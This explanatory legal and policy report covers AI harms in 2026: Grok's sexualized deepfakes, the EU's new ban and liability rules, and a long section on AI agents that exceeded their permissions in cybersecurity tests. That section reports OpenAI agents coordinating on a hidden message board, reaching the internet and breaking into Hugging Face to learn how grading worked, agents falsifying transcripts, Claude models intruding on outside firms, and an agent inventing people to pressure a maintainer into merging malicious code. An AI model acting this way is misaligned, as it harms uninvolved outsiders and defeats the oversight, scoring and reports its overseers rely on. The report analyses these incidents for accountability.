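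The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January, and the Commission announced an investigation on 26 January. Neither investigation appears to have led to a final decision by early December.

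Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted faster, blocking Grok in January, and all three had restored access by 1 February. Malaysia and the Philippines restored it after the company introduced or promised new safeguards, but before the second round of Reuters tests found that Grok still complied with two-thirds of the prompts. The reporters were in other countries, so their results do not show that the safeguards failed in Malaysia or the Philippines. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

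People shown in the pictures have also sued the company, including three teenagers from Tennessee who sued in California in March over sexual images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them. Baltimore sued the same month under consumer protection law. The plaintiffs are asking courts to hold the developer responsible for what users requested, and none of the cases appears to have reached a verdict.

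### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban. The Council and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, after the Grok incident. A separate ban covers child sexual abuse material.

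The ban on intimate images treats the parties differently.

| Party | What the ban forbids |
|---|---|
| Developer | Releasing a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them without reasonable and adequate safeguards |
| Deployer | Using a system for the purpose of making such images |
| Private user | Probably nothing directly, although criminal law may apply |

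The last row follows from the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activities. The developer's duty applies wherever the company is based, as the text published by Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. Misuse by users doesn't excuse the developer, because its safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse. The developer must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

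A developer will struggle to show compliance without tests like those described above. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Refusals by rival chatbots could be evidence of what the state of the art allows. But the regulation sets no numerical threshold for a "reproducible" outcome or a sufficient reduction, so regulators and courts will have to decide what probability of eliciting the images is too high.

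The ban would probably not have covered many of the pictures that caused the outrage. It applies to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, such as ordinary bikini edits, though it may cover pictures of people in transparent clothing. Most of the images in the Reuters test would probably be lawful under the ban, even though the reporters had told Grok that nobody had consented.

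A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) adds that individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

Enforcement was weak at first. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators they needed. Those gaps probably matter less for Grok, because the EU's AI Office has sole authority over most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and over those built into very large online platforms. A woman whose picture was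 made on a small undressing site may have to rely on a national regulator that her country has not yet appointed.

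## Agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026: harm to outsiders

In 2026, some AI agents broke into the computers of companies that had nothing to do with their work. They did so during tests of hacking skill, which developers run to find out how dangerous a new model could be. Their instructions covered only the test's own targets. Nobody had asked for the break-ins, whereas a user had asked for each of the pictures that Grok made. The known behaviour in these cases is an agent acting beyond what it is authorised to do.

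### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described earlier incidents with a model that its staff used for very long tasks. In one, the model was working on a public challenge and had instructions to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. It spent an hour getting around its restrictions and posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the challenge had already used the method it described.

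OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added software that monitors whole sessions instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

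A more serious problem developed in OpenAI's training runs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another in May, in a system that supplied them with software. One of them reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both behaviours late that month.

On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the system down. The security team closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the system, which also wiped the messages. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet. The rebuild fixed the fault the team knew about but not the behaviour that caused it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company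 missed several warning signs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They obtained some private data and took credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. They had already taken control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services.

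Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but guardrails meant to stop attackers hindered the work, so it used an open-weight Chinese model.

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents already had the answers to their tasks but expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's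 version of the software had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The share of agents that took part in the attack depends on which agents are counted. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in, as did about 58% of those that used the board at any time that week. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the overall share was probably below 4%. The agents influenced one another, so none of these figures is an elicitation probability for a single agent. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another posted "GO". Without the message board there might have been hardly any attackers, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

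OpenAI found that agents were much more likely to discuss a task on the board if none of its models had solved it before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards agents for stopping or asking for help when a task looks impossible.

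OpenAI also built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during such tasks. Adding the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's account gives no absolute rates, so the size of the remaining risk is unclear. OpenAI also says its current monitoring software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. If that software includes the improvements OpenAI made after studying the incident, it was tested on the same case it was tuned to detect.

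The independent investigation covered only part of the behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the incidents in training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the researchers say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so anyone using transcripts to map the behaviour has to allow for this. According to The Decoder, METR has called for fuller investigations that would also establish whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances.

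### Anthropic's review and the evaluation contractor

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April.

| Model | What happened to outsiders | When signs appeared that the target was real |
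|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | It continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then used a security company's credentials to get further into that company's network | It concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It eventually stopped |

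Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. The rate could be much higher among runs in which Claude was able to reach outsiders, but Anthropic does not report how many runs had a working internet connection. If only 600 did, the rate among them would be 1%.

The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. The prompts explain how the attacks started better than they explain why two of the models continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, and Anthropic concedes that how far the model went fell short of ideal behaviour.

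The faulty test environment belonged to Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several developers. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, but also calls it a misconfiguration that neither knew about. If the companies ever had to divide the cost, it could matter whether Irregular thought Anthropic wanted internet access or left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic says it will approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

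OpenAI had also hired Irregular. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular of its findings, the contractor told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a test. OpenAI (2026) attributes the break-in to a misconfigured test environment and a fictional target whose name matched a real domain. Anthropic describes the same coincidence in the Opus 4.7 case. Neither company names the site, so their models may have attacked the same one.

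A contractor that works for several developers can repeat the same mistake in all their tests. It can also warn its other clients when one finds a fault, as Irregular did, but only after someone has checked for faults. Anthropic and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand or watched the runs as they happened, and Anthropic acknowledges that they did neither.

In late September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government agency's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

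### Ten of 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a clearer count of how often agents exceeded their permissions, because it knows how many runs had an open connection. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

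Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5% to 14%, but the rate varied widely between models. The figures below are calculated from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

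These intervals are too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. The single GPT-5.6 Sol run used a credential that another developer's agent had left behind, so Sol might have had no such run if AISI had tested it alone.

The 8% is also not the rate in ordinary use, which is probably far lower. AISI had opened the internet connection and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The task was to break into a network, and errors in some prompts made it look impossible without exceeding the intended limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. A request to sort invoices, for example, does not create any of these conditions. None of the 122 runs resembled ordinary use, so reweighting them cannot produce an estimate for it.

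The choice of runs probably also raises the figure. AISI counted this batch because it had set off an alarm, and including earlier batches without incidents would lower the rate. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### Two opposite rankings of GPT-6 Astra

AISI later moved the exercise to a simulated internet, where no real person could be harmed. It tested GPT-6 Astra there before the model's release, again without the filters. In 29.2% of its runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that others will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The Astra and Sol figures would fit 48 runs each, which would give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol.

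OpenAI had reported the opposite order when it launched Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures alongside the independent findings.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's study of cheating, July | Trying an out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% | not reported |
| AISI's runs on the live internet, July | An unsanctioned action against outsiders | 3% | not tested |
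| OpenAI's launch figures | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's simulation, September | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Sol's rate runs from 3% to 48% because the tests used different situations and counted different actions. Such differences may also explain why Sol does better than Astra in some tests and worse in others. AISI built its simulation around what had gone wrong in July. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed an attack. The 29.2% rate therefore applies to a situation already known to cause problems. Astra could behave better than Sol in most situations and still much worse in this one.

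Some details make it hard to apply the result to real use. According to Help Net Security, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automatic reply left the decision to the model, and Astra sometimes treated that as a yes. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some attacks, but many agents run with nobody watching. AISI also warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, a problem the blackmail tests shared. When AISI made the instructions stricter, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

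### Pausing when the boundary is unknown

Developers and testers had to decide what to stop before they had these figures, and sometimes before they knew what had happened. In this table, a region is mapped if somebody had already measured the behaviour there.

| Decision in 2026 | What the decision-maker knew | Mapped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restores limited access to its long-running model, by July | Results of tests built from earlier failures | Yes, for those failures |
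| Anthropic stops all hacking tests, 23 July | Claude may have reached the internet in some runs | No |
| AISI stops its exercise, 28 July | One agent had proposed malicious code to a real project | No |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The July attack and similar behaviour in training | Partly |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, September | AISI's findings without filters, and its own tests | Partly |
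| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authorised scope | Partly |

Anthropic and AISI halted their tests before measuring the extent of the problem. Anthropic identified all three incidents the day after it halted its tests. Waiting for a reliable estimate of how often agents attacked outsiders would have meant letting the attacks continue. Evidence that serious harm is possible and that nobody knows its limits is enough to justify such a pause.

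Longer pauses are harder to justify when nobody knows how far a harmful behaviour extends, because they are expensive and nobody can say when they should end. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer, at what it calls significant cost. It used the time to test its research systems and add monitoring. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated incident-database entry, reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted training. External tests resumed too, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that Irregular was assessing that model by September.

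OpenAI had also changed its treatment of Astra because it was uncertain about the model's abilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the top level of its risk scale. This approach is cautious, since a developer that has not finished testing must treat the model as dangerous. But it concerns a model's abilities rather than actions taken without permission, which were the problem in the July attack.

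OpenAI's decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra show how much depends on trust in safeguards. OpenAI released Astra although its own safety report described independent tests in which the model had tried supply-chain attacks. It relied partly on filters that AISI had switched off for its tests. OpenAI then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that this model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico connects the decision to withhold it with AISI's findings, but AISI had tested a different model. Without comparable rates for the two models, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both.

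TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November and said it had stricter safeguards. On 1 December, AISI published a test in which a pre-release version broke into a well-defended simulated company network in all 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI admitting that a set-up error had again given the models more access than intended. Internet access was off this time, so the error exposed no outsiders.

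The December test measured GPT-6.2 Astra's ability, not whether it would attack a target outside its assignment. But a more capable model can do more damage each time it attacks one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the simulated company had no security staff to respond, so the perfect score does not show that the model could break into any real organisation.

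### Who bore the loss

Hugging Face lost private data and had to investigate an intrusion across its servers and repair the damage. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products. OpenAI paid for the investigation and its research was delayed, but it had chosen to run the tests and could learn from them. Hugging Face, the companies in Anthropic's review and the Australian government had not agreed to the tests and could not have known they were taking place.

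Outsiders also helped prevent harm. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer recognised the malicious code, and a member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. The developers' and testers' safeguards had not stopped the code from reaching either of them.

OpenAI said it worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave it access to a programme that offers advanced models for cyber defence. Anthropic said it was helping repair the systems of two of the three organisations it had identified. Neither company's posts mention compensation.

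An outsider who sued would have some advantages over the families suing OpenAI about suicides. The agents' records show which systems they entered, and no user asked for the attack, so the developer cannot blame misuse by a customer. OpenAI has admitted that a team saw agents reach the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack, which could help a plaintiff argue that the company failed to take reasonable care. Where strict liability applied, the plaintiff would not need to make that argument. A claim against Anthropic might be more complicated, because Anthropic and Irregular could each point to the other's part in the set-up.

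Later defendants will find it harder to argue that such attacks were unforeseeable. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises businesses on AI, wrote that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. That warning also applies to deployers, who may connect an agent to the internet without knowing how it behaves when a task is impossible.

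Outsiders can't make a claim until they know that an agent harmed them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins, which began in April. They found out only because Anthropic searched its old records after another company's agents were caught.

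## European Union rules on residual risk and defective software

The European Union regulates residual risk before and after it causes harm. The AI Act requires developers and deployers of certain systems to look for risks, reduce them and disclose those that remain. A new Product Liability Directive sets out when the maker of defective software must compensate the people it injures. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a firm in Hugging Face's position could not.

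### The developer's duties for high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act's rules on residual risk apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or emergency patient triage, or because it is part of a product that already needs outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because people ask it about their health.

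The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current wording of the rule on risk management. Throughout the life of a high-risk system, the developer must:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
- estimate the risks from intended use and from foreseeable misuse
- evaluate further risks that come to light in data from real use
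- adopt measures against the risks it has identified

Once those measures are in place, the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold and does not specify who decides. In practice, the developer decides first and must be able to defend its decision to regulators. The Commission's original proposal applied this test to "any" residual risk, but the final text refers to "relevant" residual risk, which may let a developer leave out minor hazards.

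The developer must also test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it chooses in advance. It can't change the thresholds after seeing the results. With a threshold of 1 failure in 1,000, the rule of three requires about 3,000 tests without a failure. The Act does not specify which situations the tests must cover.

Article 9 covers only part of the unexplored region. It requires developers to look for foreseeable risks, but excludes risks that neither better design nor better information could reasonably reduce. The judgement at release therefore omits failures that nobody could have foreseen, and developers have to consider them only when data from real use reveal them.

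Deployers learn about the remaining risk from the instructions for use. Under *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), these must state the accuracy the developer measured, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it, and foreseeable misuse that could endanger people. The article does not expressly require the developer to list situations it never tested. A deployer could argue that an untested language is a foreseeable circumstance that may affect accuracy. The developer could reply that it had no evidence of such an effect because it had not tested the language.

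### When the duties pass to the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If a deployer has reason to think even correct use may be dangerous, it must inform the developer and the authorities, and stop using the system. Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately. They thus help find failures after release, but the article does not require them to test the system before using it.

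The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer can take over the developer's legal role as provider. The deployer can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Freshfields, a law firm, gives the example of a third party that uses a chatbot for a high-risk purpose.

The original developer then ceases to be the provider of that system but must still help the new provider. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". This information would not include failures in Portuguese, for example, if the developer had never tested its model in that language.

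It owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave a clinic with all of a provider's duties and no access to the developer's tests. Another paragraph of Article 25 partly closes this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the underlying model to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. The exception does not apply to this requirement. If the supplier refuses to sign, the clinic's only lawful choice may be to use a different model.

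It is often unclear whether a change to a system is substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, stresses that AI systems change often. It notes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, is preparing guidelines on modifications and on how companies share responsibility.

The duties in these four articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. This gives developers a reason to avoid major fixes to old systems, because such a fix could bring a system under the full rules.

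### The Code of Practice for the largest models

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties.

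Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, though it can also consider how inclined the model is to use them. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so that the company has decided in advance what it will do if the model gets there.

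The developer must also set acceptance criteria that state when the risk at a given tier is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until the risk is acceptable.

The criteria must include a safety margin to allow for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people may get around. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer. Suppose a company will accept a harmful action in at most 1 run in 1,000, and its forecasts are often wrong by a factor of ten. It would then need a forecast below 1 in 10,000. Even that margin may be too small for very rare behaviour, since the worst forecasts by Jones and colleagues were off by far more than a factor of ten.

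Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

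The Code is mainly about catastrophes, so a developer could follow it closely without testing whether its model gives safe medical advice in Portuguese. The developer would still have to report a death that resulted from unsafe advice.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The European Union explains in its July 2026 amendments that developers can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate, but that following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. Companies that do not sign must meet the same duties in another way.

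### What the Commission can enforce

Most of the Act's rules, including enforcement powers, began to apply on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission (2026) had announced. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the timetable, shows that the article on fines for developers of general-purpose models also began to apply then, a year after those developers' duties did. The Commission can now demand documents from these developers, evaluate their models, and order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

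The AI Office has further powers over the AI systems it alone supervises, which probably include Grok. It can enter business premises, order a company to give access to its system and make the company's promises legally binding. For each day a company defies it, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

The AI Office can use these powers only to enforce duties that already apply, so before December 2027 it cannot fine a developer under Article 9 for accepting too much residual risk. National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise deployers that are independent of the developer and AI in medical devices.

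### Compensation for defective software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It applies to products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording set the start one day later, which would have left products released on 9 December outside both the old and new rules. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

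The directive works through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The courts would apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible, and the injured person might have a claim against the state for the delay.

The directive expressly counts software as a product, whereas American courts are still deciding whether chatbots are products. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a recital in the directive's explanatory introduction counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

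A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, and the needs of its intended users. If a developer later releases a fix or a better version, that does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

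The injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, and damage to private property and data. A woman whose photograph Grok had altered would need a recognised psychological injury, not just distress.

Proving a defect in a language model could be very hard for someone who has seen only one conversation. The directive helps in several ways:

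- Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
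- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. This defence does not apply when the defect is due to software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its model online and can change it at any time therefore stays responsible for it. This partly offsets the AI Act's incentive to leave an old system unchanged.

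No contract can reduce the developer's liability to the injured person, but developers and deployers can still agree on how to split the cost.

### When a defect counts as undiscoverable

Under the development-risk defence, a developer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. The defence determines who pays for much of the residual risk that testing has missed, because the injured person, rather than the developer, bears the loss if it succeeds.

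A developer does not escape liability merely by showing that it did not know about the defect, or that its competitors do not test for such defects either. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard under the old directive was the most advanced knowledge, whatever the usual practice in the industry, but that this knowledge had to be accessible. The court's Advocate General gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know.

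Anyone can download tools that search language models for failures, such as Bloom and Petri. An injured person could argue that a failure was discoverable if a published method would have found it. She could add that the cost of the search is irrelevant, because the directive's test is whether the failure could be discovered, not what a reasonable company would have spent. Excusing the developer because a search was expensive would make liability depend on negligence, which the law was meant to avoid.

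The developer's best answer is that a method for finding failures does not amount to knowledge of a particular failure. With unlimited time, a search could find almost anything. If the existence of a method were enough to defeat the defence, it could hardly ever succeed for AI, yet the EU chose to keep it in a directive that covers software. Hindsight can also make a failure seem easier to discover than it was, because finding it may take only minutes once an accident has shown where to look.

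An experiment could help a court choose between these arguments. Experts who know nothing about the accident could run the published method on the version of the model that caused it, with a budget that was realistic at the time. If 19 of 20 searches found the failure, it would be hard to call it undiscoverable, but the developer would have a much better case if only one did. The failure rate matters too, because a failure that occurs in one conversation in ten million could take about 30 million random tests to find. The developer has to prove the defence, so a court left in doubt should decide for the injured person.

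European courts have disagreed about a similar problem with infected blood. In 1999, an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood that carried HIV, because no test could have detected the virus in that donation. In 2001, an English court rejected it for blood that carried hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donations were infected but could not tell which, and the court held that the defence was not available once the general risk was known.

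Developers of language models are in a similar position, since they all know that their models fail in some untested situations. On the English court's reasoning, that general knowledge might rule out the defence almost every time. Under the Dutch approach, the defence would depend on whether a test could have revealed the particular failure. Many developers would probably struggle to meet that standard too, because they can run any input they think of, whereas the blood bank had no test that worked.

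The timing of a discovery also matters, because the directive refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period when the manufacturer controlled the product. Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in January, and in June researchers publish the first method that would reveal a certain failure. The defence might work against someone injured in May, but it would be much weaker against someone injured in September. The developer could argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date, though the reference to control would then have little purpose. A developer that instead published its model's parameters in January may have lost control of the downloaded copies then, since it cannot change them.

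The defence varies by country. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it under the old directive, and states with such a rule can keep it if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. States can also remove the defence for specific categories of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest.

### A fix in English and a patient in Lisbon

Suppose that a developer releases a triage assistant in autumn 2028, after both sets of postponed duties have started. The assistant sorts patients by urgency based on the symptoms they describe. During development, it told some English-speaking patients with signs of a heart attack to wait for a routine appointment. The developer retrained it on English examples and then ran 3,000 tests in English without a failure, but did not test it in Portuguese. A clinic in Lisbon uses the assistant in Portuguese, the same mistake recurs, and a patient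 suffers lasting heart damage.

Article 9 required the developer to consider Portuguese if it sold the assistant for use in Portugal. Even if the developer intended the assistant only for English, a Lisbon clinic using it in Portuguese is an obvious example of foreseeable misuse. The English tests put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, but they set no upper limit for Portuguese. The developer therefore had little basis for judging the residual risk acceptable there. It could have translated the tests or blocked other languages. Under Article 13, it should also have told the clinic that the assistant's accuracy figures came from English conversations.

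If the developer's instructions listed Portuguese as a supported language, the clinic was entitled to rely on them, but it still needed someone competent to oversee the assistant. If the instructions limited the assistant to English, the clinic broke Article 26, though this does not excuse the developer for ignoring a foreseeable misuse. After the injury, the clinic has to notify the developer and the authorities immediately.

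A different arrangement could change who has the provider's duties and whom the patient can sue under the directive.

| What the clinic did | Provider under the AI Act | Possible defendants under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant as supplied | Developer | Developer |
| Put its own name on the assistant | Clinic, unless a contract allocates the duties differently | Developer, and the clinic if it presents itself as the manufacturer |
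| Turned a general chatbot into a triage tool | Clinic | Clinic if it counts as the tool's manufacturer, and the developer if the chatbot itself was defective |

The AI Act moves the provider's duties from one company to another, but the directive can add a second defendant without releasing the first. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either.

Suppose the clinic used the assistant as supplied. The patient sues the developer under the Portuguese law that implements the directive. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. Her options may be clearer than those of people elsewhere. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. Tran considers the American developer's liability legally unsettled.

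The patient then asks the court to order disclosure of the test records. The developer cannot hand over Portuguese tests that it never ran, so the court does not apply the presumption for withholding evidence. But the records would show that the developer knew about the failure in English and did not check other languages. If she proves that this broke Article 9 of the AI Act, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. If she had been injured in early 2027, she could not have used this argument, because the first of the Act's high-risk duties apply about a year after the directive does. She would have had to rely on another safety law, such as the rules for medical devices, or prove the defect some other way.

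Delayed treatment is a typical result of defective triage, so the court would probably presume causation too. The developer could try to show that her heart would have suffered the same damage with prompt treatment. It cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the clinic, and a contract that puts all the risk on the clinic does not bind her. If she was partly at fault, for example by ignoring clear advice to call an ambulance, the court could reduce her compensation.

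The development-risk defence looks weak here. If the assistant made the mistake in 5% of Portuguese conversations about heart symptoms, 60 tests translated from the developer's existing English versions would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. The defence would be more plausible if the error occurred only once in a million conversations, after an unusual combination of symptoms and phrasing that no one had linked to the mistake.

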